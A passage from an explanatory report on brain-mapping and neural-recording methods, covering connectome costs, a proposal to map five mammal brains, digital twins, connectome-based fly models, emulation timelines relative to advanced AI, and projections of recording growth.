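Payne attributes more than 95% of the cost to proofreading, though by these numbers its share is between 86% and 95%. Even free proofreading would leave a bill of $1.1 billion, or nearly $16 a neuron, so engineers would have to make every step much cheaper to reach $30 million. The savings in the table would bring the total to between $38 million and $110 million, so Marblestone and Payne's prediction is slightly more optimistic than Payne's best case. The prediction might be realistic for a second or third brain, once a project has paid for its microscopes and worked out its methods.

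The best evidence so far for cheaper proofreading comes from software. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI system, PATHFINDER, that increased proofreaders' output 84-fold on high-quality electron microscope images. If it did equally well throughout a mouse's brain, proofreading would cost less than $5 per neuron instead of $400, and about $330 million for the whole brain. That is still 11 times the predicted total. Barcodes might close most of the remaining gap, but their eightfold improvement came from a sample one fifty-thousandth the volume of a mouse's brain. Payne and colleagues also point out that nobody has traced neurons through sliced tissue measuring a full millimetre in all three dimensions. A mouse's brain would require doing so about 500 times.

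Storage is another large cost. At two bytes per voxel, the images of a mouse's brain would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and Payne estimates that keeping them in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Recent compression methods shrink such data 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would leave about 8,000 terabytes. A project could instead trace the neurons as the images arrive and discard the originals. But nobody yet knows which details of a cell matter most, and without the images researchers could not go back for a feature they had overlooked.

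### The plan for five mammals

In a proposal published in August 2025, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years. The money would go to a focused research organisation, a non-profit that hires a full-time team to pursue one engineering goal and then winds down. About $50 million of the total would buy microscopes, robots and storage, and the rest would pay for staff, supplies and computing.

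The organisation would map five brains from four species: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies with a single breeding female.

In the first year, the team would install the microscopes and release images of about 10 cubic millimetres of brain. By the end of the second, it would finish the male mouse, with the main transmitters and cell types labelled. In the third year, it would label the reward circuits, the part most relevant to AI. It would add the other three species in the fourth year and complete the data in the fifth.

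The early steps are the hardest to believe. The team would have to increase the volume a thousandfold in a year to get from PRISM's published sample to 10 cubic millimetres, and then another fiftyfold the next year. In its roadmap, E11 Bio aimed for a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, starting from October 2025, the volume would reach the size of a mouse's brain in mid-2030. Sven Dorkenwald, who helped lead the fly and mouse mapping projects, expects a complete mouse connectome to take 10 to 15 years. Payne leads E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched it, so both have a professional interest in the more optimistic estimate, though they also know the technology unusually well.

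The plan also has a scientific weakness, because it covers only one brain for each species and sex. Researchers could not tell whether a difference between the vole and the mouse was typical of their species or specific to those two animals. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much wiring varies between individual mice. Researchers could measure that variation by mapping a few small regions in many animals before anyone pays to map more whole brains.

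As of late 2026, Congress does not appear to have funded the proposal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports related work through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme. The programme's first 11 grants were due to total $150 million over five years, according to NINDS, the government's neurology institute. That is as much as the five-brain plan would need, but it is spread across teams at more than 40 institutions that are developing different methods. In May, NIH (2026) posted a new call for proposals as it continues to seek ways to map entire brains.

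### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. If imaging a mouse brain takes 80 years of microscope time, imaging a human brain would take about 190,000 years, or twice that if the microscopes ran at the lower of their two speeds. Finishing in a decade would therefore take 19,000 to 38,000 electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a published estimate of 30,000, near the middle of this range. Buying that many would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintaining them for three to five years would cost about as much again.

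These calculations assume voxels of 10 nanometres and machines that run day and night, and they cover only the imaging of one brain. Technicians would also have to preserve the whole organ and cut it into pieces without losing fibres at the cuts, which becomes harder as brains get larger. At the human sample's rate of 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading would take 150 million people a year, working 2,000 hours each. A human connectome is therefore not feasible until software can correct almost all of its own errors.

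The raw images would occupy 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the digital storage that existed in 2025. Compression could reduce this to about 20 exabytes, which a few of the largest data centres could hold. Moving the data would also be manageable. Imaging a brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression, less than the detectors at CERN's particle collider generate before they filter their data.

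*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects that mapping might cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. But a human brain contains about twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain, so the price per neuron would probably be higher for humans than for mice.

PRISM's barcodes would not solve this problem, because neurons have to make the tags while they are alive. A future donor would need gene therapy that reached almost every cell in the brain. LICONN is a better candidate for human samples because it works on tissue without added genes, but in its first form it would need nearly 900,000 years of microscope time to image a human brain. SYNAPSE could image one in a little over two years, running continuously at its current speed, but it would produce a valuable atlas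 of cells and pathways, not a connectome.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome is strong evidence about a mechanism's parts, the first check in the test. It can rule out accounts that require connections the brain doesn't have. It can also support an account by confirming the connections it predicts, as happened with the fly's compass. But dead tissue has no activity to measure or perturb, so a connectome can't meet the second or third check.

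The strength of each synapse is one of the most important quantities missing from a wiring map. Two neurons might each form ten synapses onto a third, but one might make the third cell fire reliably while the other barely affects it, depending on how much transmitter they release and which receptors receive it. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so images give a rough estimate of strength, but not the exact values that a model would need. Researchers hope to infer some of these values from the structure, but nobody has yet done this for a whole brain.

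Neuromodulators can change how an entire circuit behaves without visibly changing its wiring. Peptides are especially hard to account for because they can drift through tissue and act on cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Two voles with identical connectomes could behave differently if one had more receptors for a peptide involved in bonding. Expansion microscopy can label some of these molecules, and researchers have imaged about 20 proteins in expanded tissue. Imaging hundreds throughout a brain would require far more rounds of staining and imaging.

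A map also records a single moment, and no one can map the same brain twice. Synapses can change within minutes, and branches of axons and dendrites can grow or retract over days. If two mice differ in wiring after one of them has learned a task, the learning might have caused the difference, but it might equally have been there beforehand.

### Smaller targets

Because of these gaps, mapping a small region with good molecular labels might explain more than mapping a whole brain without them. Davi Bock, whose team took the 21 million images behind the female fly's connectome, has also turned to smaller projects. He is using a $19 million programme to image samples for researchers who lack their own electron microscopes, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Many of these projects would compare several samples rather than map one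 enormous volume.

The hypothalamus is an obvious candidate for work on innate rewards. In a mouse it occupies roughly 10 cubic millimetres, about the size of the five-brain plan's first-year sample. One fast electron microscope could image that volume in less than two years, and four could do it in about five months. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists mapping 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain among projects that would cost $10 million or more. Researchers could proofread only some of the cells. Correcting 5,000 neurons of the types most relevant to social behaviour would cost $2 million at today's price of $400 each.

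Such a project would lose the connections that leave the block, including many between the hypothalamus and the dopamine neurons that influence learning elsewhere. Researchers could recover some of this information by labelling cells in the living animal according to where their axons go. They could also film some of the neurons through an implanted lens while the animal meets a partner or a stranger, then look for the same cells in the map. With two or three voles and as many mice, they could start to separate differences between species from differences between individuals.

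A human hypothalamus is larger than an entire mouse brain, so mapping all of it would be at least as demanding as producing the first whole-mouse connectome. Mapping small blocks from donated brains is more realistic. If technicians preserve the tissue soon enough after death, these maps could show whether people have the cell types and local connections that animal experiments have identified as important.

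## Turning recordings and wiring into tested models

To turn recordings and wiring maps into an explanation, researchers have to build a model that predicts from them what the brain will do, then test its predictions against a real brain. Some models only imitate the responses of recorded neurons, while others copy the connections between them.

### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

A digital twin is a model that imitates the recorded responses of a brain area. Wang, Fahey and colleagues built the best-known one in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). They used two-photon calcium imaging to record the visual cortex of mice watching films, then trained an artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of data from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice.

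The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looks from the mouse's point of view. Another uses running speed and pupil size to represent how alert the mouse is. Both feed a large core, which does most of the processing and extracts features from the film. The last part predicts each neuron's response from the core's 512 features at one point in the image, using a weighted sum:

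*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*f*₅₁₂

Each *f* is the strength of a feature, and each *w* is how strongly the neuron responds to it. The models of all the mice share one core, but every neuron has its own weights. To model a new mouse, the team kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts.

Because neurons are noisy, the team divided each correlation between predicted and real responses by the correlation a perfect model could reach. If noise limited a perfect model to 0.6, a correlation of 0.39 would score 0.65. For four new mice, models with the shared core scored above 0.65 on new films after less than 30 minutes of training data, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of data to do so.

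The twin also worked on kinds of image that were not in its training data, including moving dots, noise and drifting striped patches. With just 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching ordinary film, it scored 0.55 on the striped patches. The team also used the twin to estimate the angle of line that each neuron responds to most strongly. For the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the estimate typically differed from the measured angle by only 4 degrees.

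Researchers can run far more experiments on a twin than on a mouse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images for each neuron. It also cites several earlier studies in which experiments in living animals confirmed a twin's prediction of the image that would excite a neuron most. But a twin can be biased. According to *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, one twin placed the spots to which neurons respond closer to the centre of the screen than traditional measurements did. A surprising result from a twin therefore still needs to be tested in an animal.

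### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Wang and colleagues found that the twin's weights contain some information about anatomy. They applied the model to the MICrONS mouse, whose cortex other researchers had filmed and then mapped. Software using only the weights sorted neurons into 11 cell types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue that such matches do not show how the cortex computes. They point out that Ptolemy predicted the planets' movements accurately with a false theory of what moved them. They also describe an AI model that predicted simulated orbits well but failed at related physics problems, so it had apparently not learned Newton's laws.

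Twins that predict equally well can also work differently inside. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight types of network on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. Two had almost identical prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, but the team could read the angle of a striped pattern from the internal activity of one network 78% of the time and from the other 61% of the time. Better predictors tended to contain more of this visual information, so prediction scores are a useful guide, but they can't show which network is more like the cortex.

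A more basic problem with Wang's twin is that its modelled neurons do not affect one another. Each neuron's predicted response comes directly from the core, so if a researcher deletes neuron A from the twin, the prediction for neuron B stays the same, whereas in the mouse B might fall silent. The twin therefore cannot predict the effect of silencing a cell, which the third check in the test for a mechanism requires. It does much better on the fourth check, prediction under new conditions. That may be enough for developers who want to copy whatever makes vision robust, but the twin covers only passive viewing and reveals little about how a mouse chooses what to do.

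No one can record tens of thousands of neurons in a person, so the nearest human equivalents are models that predict brain scans. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, a successor to Meta's prize-winning model. It reproduces results from several large collections of scans, and its creators hope researchers will use it to try out experiments before scanning anyone. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that TRIBE v2 inherits the slow timing of blood flow and does not explain how receptors or connections produce the activity it predicts.

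### A fly's brain in a computer

A model built from a wiring map can represent the effect of one neuron on another. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled more than 125,000 neurons of the female fly's brain. They used the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and software's best guess at each neuron's transmitter. In all other respects they treated the neurons as identical. Two equations describe each one:

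d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V* is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from its synapses. The input fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage returns to rest with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. The team chose only the 0.275 itself and took the other values from earlier measurements and models.

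A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons sent a signal through the network to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. The signal reached that neuron every time with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 simulations with the connection strengths shuffled at random.

The team then ran a broader test in living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

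| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 87%. The model's success at finding the types that do cause extension is more informative. It found 10 of the 14, with only one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% if this experiment is excluded.

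Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Other researchers had suggested that a little-known group of taste neurons attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both would. Calcium imaging confirmed this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cause the difference, but this explanation still needs testing.

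All the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so it misses cases in which a cell works by shutting off another cell's constant inhibition. It also failed on a cell type that seems to depend on peptides, which the model leaves out. Even so, it meets the third and fourth checks better than any digital twin, at least for short chains from a sensation to a movement. The fly's motives are harder to model, because hunger and past experience act largely through chemical signals and changes in synapses that the model ignores.

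### Different settings, same activity

Modelling would be easier if only one set of values fitted each recording. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate is

*r* = *k*(*wx* + *c*)

where *x* is the activity of the cell that drives it, *w* is the strength of the connection, *k* is how readily the neuron responds, and *c* is any current that an experimenter adds. Without added current, a neuron with *k* = 2 and *w* = 3 fires at exactly the same rate as one with *k* = 3 and *w* = 2, since both give *r* = 6*x*. A longer recording would never distinguish them. But if the experimenter adds a current of 1, the first neuron's rate rises by 2 and the second's by 3.

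Real neurons have many such quantities, so the ambiguity is much greater. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), a study of circuits that produce rhythmic movements, explains that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike yet respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. This makes the circuits hard to control, but it also means a disturbance reveals differences that can't be seen in ordinary activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend using wiring maps to choose which neurons to stimulate, and measuring how strongly each neuron affects the others.

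Knowing how neurons are wired together leaves far fewer values to estimate when modelling them. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types that help a fly to see movement. Without the wiring, they would have had to estimate more than a million connection strengths. Using the wiring and assuming that cells of the same type behave alike left only 734 unknown values. They estimated these by training the model to detect movement in video, which they assumed to be the circuit's function, and used no recordings of neural activity.

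The team repeated the training 50 times and got a different set of values each time. The ten models that performed best still agreed with much of what was known about the fly. Their typical responses correctly showed whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and they identified the cells that detect the direction of movement. When the team kept the wiring but set the other values at random, the model still predicted the preferences for light or dark, but predicted direction poorly. The wiring and the task were both necessary. This approach will be harder to apply to thought, because nobody can state the task of a circuit in the prefrontal cortex as precisely as "detect movement".

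A model can be trained on a few recordings instead of a known task. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used one simulated network as a stand-in for a brain and trained a second to imitate it. The second network had the same wiring but was not given the properties of the individual neurons. After training on the activity of a small number of neurons, it could predict the rest well above chance, which a network without the wiring could not do. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a preprint on the same theory, also reports that wiring alone is often insufficient.

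The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended on the complexity of the network's activity, not the size of the network. In the fly's compass, a single angle describes the position of the bump of activity, so recordings from a few cells roughly reveal what all the others are doing. If the same is true of some human circuits, the hundred or so neurons that a probe records in an operating theatre could be far more useful than we would expect from so few cells.

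Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the theory only on simulated networks, including two with the wiring of real fly circuits, and they gave the imitator the equations its neurons obeyed. Nobody knows the right equations for a brain. The theory also requires the wiring of the same circuit that was recorded, and without it a small sample of neurons can mislead. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* shows that a model trained on only some of a circuit's neurons can arrive at the wrong mechanism.

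Surgery is one way to give modellers both recordings and wiring from the same piece of human cortex. Researchers could use Neuropixels probes to record from tissue that a surgeon is about to remove, then preserve the tissue and map its connections. Matching each recorded unit to a cell in the images would be difficult, and the map would not include any connections to the rest of the brain.

*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, built from wiring maps, measurements of synapses and cells, and Neuropixels recordings. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics chip. The model learned only from brief responses to moving stripes, yet it also reproduced responses to natural scenes. Training changed the inhibitory connections most and gave some groups of inhibitory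 cells an unusually large influence over the network. Researchers could now test this result by silencing the same groups in living mice. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* found that networks with realistic biological constraints predicted the effects of perturbations better than standard networks did, which gives some reason to expect that such tests will go well.

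Even a good model may allow several explanations. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for the smallest set of neurons that could do the job of a wiring-based model circuit. Only one set qualified under a strict limit on errors, but at least three did when the limit was twice as loose. Anyone who claims to have found "the" circuit for a behaviour should therefore state how accurate the account has to be.

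### Which animal results apply to people

Nearly all of these models describe flies or mice, because researchers can map and perturb those animals' neurons. How much the models reveal about people depends on the circuit.

The basic signals for learning from reward seem to be widely shared across species. Dopamine neurons in rodents and monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease have recorded similar responses in people playing for money. The hypothalamus is also evolutionarily old, and faults in one of its receptors cause severe overeating in both mice and people. Navigation may well work similarly across species too. Rats and humans both have hippocampal neurons that fire when they are in a particular place, and in humans this includes places in a virtual town.

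Even when two species share a molecule or brain region, it may not work the same way in both. Drug experiments had long suggested that prairie voles need the oxytocin receptor to form lasting pairs, but voles that scientists bred without the receptor still formed them. Researchers can misjudge a molecule's role even within one species, so they should be careful about extending a result from voles to human compassion. The hippocampus also seems to differ between rodents and humans, since Bausch and colleagues found few of the combination neurons in humans that rodent recordings suggest.

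The cortex differs more between mice and people. Human cortical neurons are sparser and tend to have longer dendrites. Some serotonin receptor genes are active in different cell types in the two species, so the same chemical may affect their circuits differently. A model that depends on exact values from mice will probably fail in people, but one that depends on a general arrangement, such as two groups of cells that inhibit each other, has a better chance. Researchers can look for that arrangement in donated human tissue and test the model's broader predictions with electrodes or ultrasound.

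Language has no such animal model. Songbirds learn sequences of sounds and can help explain how a brain controls the voice, but no animal is known to combine words into an unlimited number of new sentences. Zador and colleagues note that people use separate brain areas for language and for other kinds of thinking, and that animals can learn, navigate and make decisions without language. So animal experiments could explain much about human choices, but not how people reason in words or judge an act that someone has only described to them.

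AI models may partly fill this gap, because researchers can examine and alter every part of them. Serre and Pavlick describe language models in which adding the same pattern of internal activity turns many different words into their opposites, and they suggest looking for similar patterns in people. Courellis and colleagues have already found something comparable in the hippocampus, in their experiment on hidden rules. But researchers can get only hypotheses about the brain from language models. To test those hypotheses, they would still have to change the activity of human neurons.

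### Simulation and emulation

An emulation is the most ambitious kind of model. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from a simulation, which may match a brain's outputs without reproducing their internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned. An emulation would have the memory only if the writer did.

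By this standard, nobody has emulated any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten properties, and none did well on all of them. Models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviours. The most detailed models of the mouse brain cover only part of it. Programmers have run networks approaching the size of the human brain, but with simplified neurons and no map of a real person's connections. Those runs tested the computers but revealed little about the brain.

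The hardest gap to fill may be the rules by which synapses change. A brain alters its own connections as it learns, so an emulation with fixed synapses could respond for a while but would form no lasting memories. In one well-known rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one:

change in strength = *A* *e*^(−Δ*t*/*τ*)

where Δ*t* is the time between the two spikes, *τ* is how quickly the effect fades as that time grows, and *A* is the largest possible change. If the cells fire in the opposite order, the synapse weakens. But this rule comes from experiments under artificial conditions. In a living brain, the change also depends on dopamine, sleep, stress, the type of cell and the synapse's own history.

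Small errors in such a rule could add up. If an error strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% each day, the synapse would be 38 times too strong after a year unless something corrected it. Researchers can't easily measure the true rules, because they can map each brain's synapses only once. They can watch some synapses change in living mice, but they can't follow every synapse in a circuit for weeks.

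### Whether human emulation could come before advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers once hoped that emulated people, who would have human values from the start, could help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI. According to a 2026 argument, they would arrive too late. Scientists would have to build enough microscopes to image a human brain, learn the rules for synapses, and test the entire process on mice before risking a human brain. Advanced AI is likely to arrive within 5 to 20 years, probably before scientists could finish these steps.

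By the same argument, even very capable AI could not make emulation immediate. It could trace neurons and design experiments quickly, but lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and preserving and staining tissue takes weeks. Human emulation would therefore take at least six months after such AI appeared, and probably over a year.

Running an emulation would also be expensive. If a brain has 170 trillion synapses and a computer needs 16 bytes to describe each one, the emulation needs 2.7 million gigabytes of memory. The largest graphics chips that Zanichelli and colleagues considered hold 288 gigabytes each, so one brain would need about 9,400 of them. Simulating learning in the synapses might double the memory, which would bring the cost to about $38,000 an hour at $2 an hour per chip. The same chips could run hundreds or thousands of copies of an AI model.

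Published timelines support this conclusion. In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and considered human emulation likely to be a few decades away. The fly and fish emulations could therefore arrive between 2029 and 2034, within the ten-year window, but a human emulation would fall well outside it. One of the institute's researchers helped write the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, so these estimates come from people who want the field to succeed and have little reason to be pessimistic.

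Still, the argument assumes that spending on emulation will stay modest and that AI will keep improving, and either assumption could be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a large investment might speed it up, though money can't remove every delay. If AI progress stalled or governments agreed on a long pause, emulation would have more time, and people might have a stronger reason to want it. The cost of computing is the weakest part of the case, because most synapses are inactive at any moment and a simpler model might do the same job.

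A better reply is that the research could be useful long before anyone emulates a person. An accurate emulation of a fly would show which biological details a model needs, and modellers could apply that knowledge to parts of larger brains. Even in the 2026 argument, findings about reward circuits and how values form are expected to come well before a complete emulation. A model of a vole's hypothalamus that correctly predicted how silencing particular cells changes what the animal learns to value would be more useful to an AI developer than a human emulation that arrived in 2050.

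## How fast the methods are improving

Researchers can test a model of human thought only against recordings from people, and those recordings are still small. AI models' time horizons are doubling every few months, while the number of neurons scientists can record at once has taken years to double.

### The growth curve

In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording gathered 56 studies from about five decades and plotted the largest number of neurons that anyone had recorded at once. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* describes the result, a fairly steady doubling every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. The title refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If growth continues at the same rate, the number of neurons after *t* years is

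*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

where *N*₀ is the number today and *T* is the doubling time. Stevenson and Kording expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Researchers now make such recordings routinely, but in animals.

Stevenson later revised the doubling time to about six years, and other fits to similar data range from 3.6 to 6.7 years. The fits differ partly because growth seems to have sped up, so methods that give more weight to the largest recordings produce a shorter doubling time. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running list of electrode studies, still gives about seven years.

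These estimates are for electrodes. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) added newer studies and found that the 2011 prediction had held, while calcium imaging had grown faster.

Imaging is slower than electrodes, so Zanichelli and colleagues account for speed by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of useful measurements per neuron each second, up to a maximum of 200. Filming a million mouse neurons at two frames a second yields 2 million measurements a second, the same as recording 10,000 neurons with electrodes fast enough to reach the maximum. They estimate that bandwidth, measured this way, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. A hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, so over the 17 years to 2025 the doubling time was about 2.6 years.

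Most of the rise came from optical imaging in animals. Electrode recordings grew roughly tenfold, from a few hundred neurons to several thousand, which implies a doubling time of about five years. Over the same period, calcium imaging grew from a few thousand neurons to about a million in mice, and voltage imaging grew from hundreds to tens of thousands. Neither imaging method works in a living person, so the 2.6-year doubling time is a poor guide to how quickly human recordings will improve.

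### A projection for people

In 2026, the uFINE team reported recording 135 neurons at once in one patient. Suppose that the goal is 10,000, about as many as a third of a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(10,000 / 135) ≈ 6.2

At 7.4 years per doubling, this would take 46 years. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the starting point and the doubling time. The two-year column assumes that human recordings could grow about as fast as imaging has in animals.

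| Neurons at the start | Doublings | Years at 7.4 each | Years at 6 each | Years at 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (average Neuropixels insertion in the 2022 San Francisco study) | 7.5 | 56 | 45 | 15 |
| 135 (best uFINE recording) | 6.2 | 46 | 37 | 12 |
| 202 (best early Neuropixels recording) | 5.6 | 42 | 34 | 11 |
| 1,000 (a possible new device) | 3.3 | 25 | 20 | 7 |

Only one of the twelve combinations reaches 10,000 neurons by the end of 2036, when the ten-year window closes, and it requires both a new device and the fastest growth. At the historical rate, the number of neurons would grow from 135 to about 340 by then. To get from 135 to 10,000 in that time, engineers would have to double the number every 1.6 years.

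Neuron counts in human recordings may not follow a smooth curve. *Large-scale neural recordings with single neuron resolution using Neuropixels probes in human cortex* reported more than 200 neurons in one patient in 2022, so the 135 reported four years later is a decrease. Both counts are best cases, so they are weak evidence of the trend.

Progress in recording neurons in people has come mainly from new devices. At best, a bundle of microwires records an average of 2.7 neurons, while a Neuropixels insertion averaged 54 in the 2022 study. That twentyfold increase equals 32 years of growth at the historical rate. The improvement per patient is smaller because one patient can have a dozen bundles. Mass General gives a range of 10 to 150 neurons for older technology, so the best older recordings were not far behind the new probe.

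The next large increase in the number of neurons recorded might not require an invention. Five probes that each performed as well as the best early one would record about 1,000 neurons. But a surgical team would have to insert all five within the time the operation allows, and the patient would face the risks of five insertions.

### Recording every neuron

In a 2023 online comment, the neurotechnology researcher Sumner Norman extended the curve to whole brains. Norman assumed a starting point of 10,000 neurons, which the comment called optimistic, and a doubling time of 7.4 years. The comment concluded that researchers could record every neuron in a mouse by 2030 and in a human by 2104. With the comment's round figures of 100 million and 100 billion neurons, the times should be

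mouse: 7.4 × log₂(100,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 98 years

human: 7.4 × log₂(100,000,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 172 years

or about 2121 and 2195. The gap of 74 years between Norman's dates is correct, because a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons and a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. The mistake is in the mouse date, which allows seven years, about one doubling, for a ten-thousandfold increase. Correcting it supports the comment's main argument, that electrodes will not scale to a whole brain.

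The same calculation gives 218 years if it starts from the 135 neurons recorded in a person. Yongjia, an electronics engineer writing on a Delft University of Technology blog, used the original 2011 trend to get 220 years and thought even that might be a little optimistic. Urai and colleagues estimated in 2021 that complete recordings of a mouse's brain were between two decades and a century away. Zanichelli and colleagues describe reaching 100 million neurons as a key challenge for the coming decade. Reaching that number from today's million would require doubling the count every year and a half, which is faster than recording bandwidth has grown since 2008.

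### Heat, space and data

An exponential curve also doesn't account for physical limits. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) calculates what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain a thousand times a second.

Heat is the main problem for microscopes. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that blood could carry away about 40 milliwatts of added heat before the mouse's brain warmed by more than 2°C. A two-photon microscope has to send at least one laser pulse to each neuron for each frame. With pulses of 0.1 nanojoules, the power is

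100,000,000 neurons × 1,000 frames a second × 0.1 nanojoules = 10 watts

which is 250 times the limit. Recordings of a minute or so could use somewhat more power than the limit allows, because the brain takes two or three minutes to warm up fully. Much brighter sensors could reduce the power to about 100 milliwatts. Another option is a sensor that makes its own light, as fireflies do. All the neurons together would then emit only about 0.1 milliwatts, but making the light would use roughly a fifth of the chemical energy that each cell can produce.

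Electrodes avoid this problem but have a short reach. A spike's voltage falls off so steeply that the greatest distance at which an electrode can detect it is approximately

*r* = *r*₀ ln(*S*)

where *r*₀ is about 28 micrometres and *S* is the ratio between the voltage of a spike right beside the electrode and the background noise. With *S* = 100, the reach is about 130 micrometres. An electrode ten times more sensitive would reach only 190.

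If each electrode could detect neurons up to 130 micrometres away, about 130,000 electrodes could detect every neuron in a mouse's brain. But each would pick up about 800 cells, and Marblestone and colleagues judged that software could separate ten at most. At ten neurons per electrode, a mouse would need 7.5 million electrodes. Their wires could be no thicker than about 0.4 micrometres if they were to displace at most 1% of the brain. The 1% limit was a guess, since nobody knew how much material a brain can tolerate. Just amplifying the signals inside the brain would take about 500 milliwatts, more than ten times the heat limit.

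*Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* notes that supports and wiring, rather than recording sites, take up most of a probe's volume. Some neuroscientists measure the damage a probe does by its "butcher number", the number of neurons it destroys for each one it records. This number has been estimated at about 200 for the Utah array and 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe. Even at 2.5, a device could record at most 29% of the neurons in a region, because it would destroy the rest.

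The data would also be hard to transmit. Recording one bit per neuron every millisecond would produce 75 billion bits a second for a mouse and 86 trillion for a person. Compression could reduce this by a factor of 10 to 100. Marblestone and colleagues found that radio transmitters inside the brain would use too much power to send this much data, but that infrared light or ultrasound might work.

The movement of water molecules prevents MRI from resolving anything smaller than about 40 micrometres. A cube of that width would hold about two human cortical neurons, but researchers would have to replace the blood signal with one that comes more directly from neurons to reach that resolution. Ultrasound would need a frequency of about 100 MHz to separate single cells, which brain tissue and bone absorb strongly.

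These limits rule out complete recordings for now, but they are much less of an obstacle to recording 10,000 neurons in a person. With one channel per neuron, the raw signals would come to about a billion bits a second, which a cable can carry, and amplifying them would take around 5 milliwatts. At 54 neurons per insertion, the recording would require 185 probes. Even if each were as large as the 45 mm Neuropixels and fully inserted, all 185 would displace about 0.01% of the brain. But each insertion could damage a blood vessel, so no surgeon would make that many for research.

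Wireless implants have less room to add channels. Safety guidelines limit the heat from an implant's surface to 40 milliwatts per square centimetre, and by 2013 one device with only 96 channels had come close to that limit. Modern electronics are more efficient, but an implant with 10,000 channels would still have to process most of its data before sending it.

### What more neurons add

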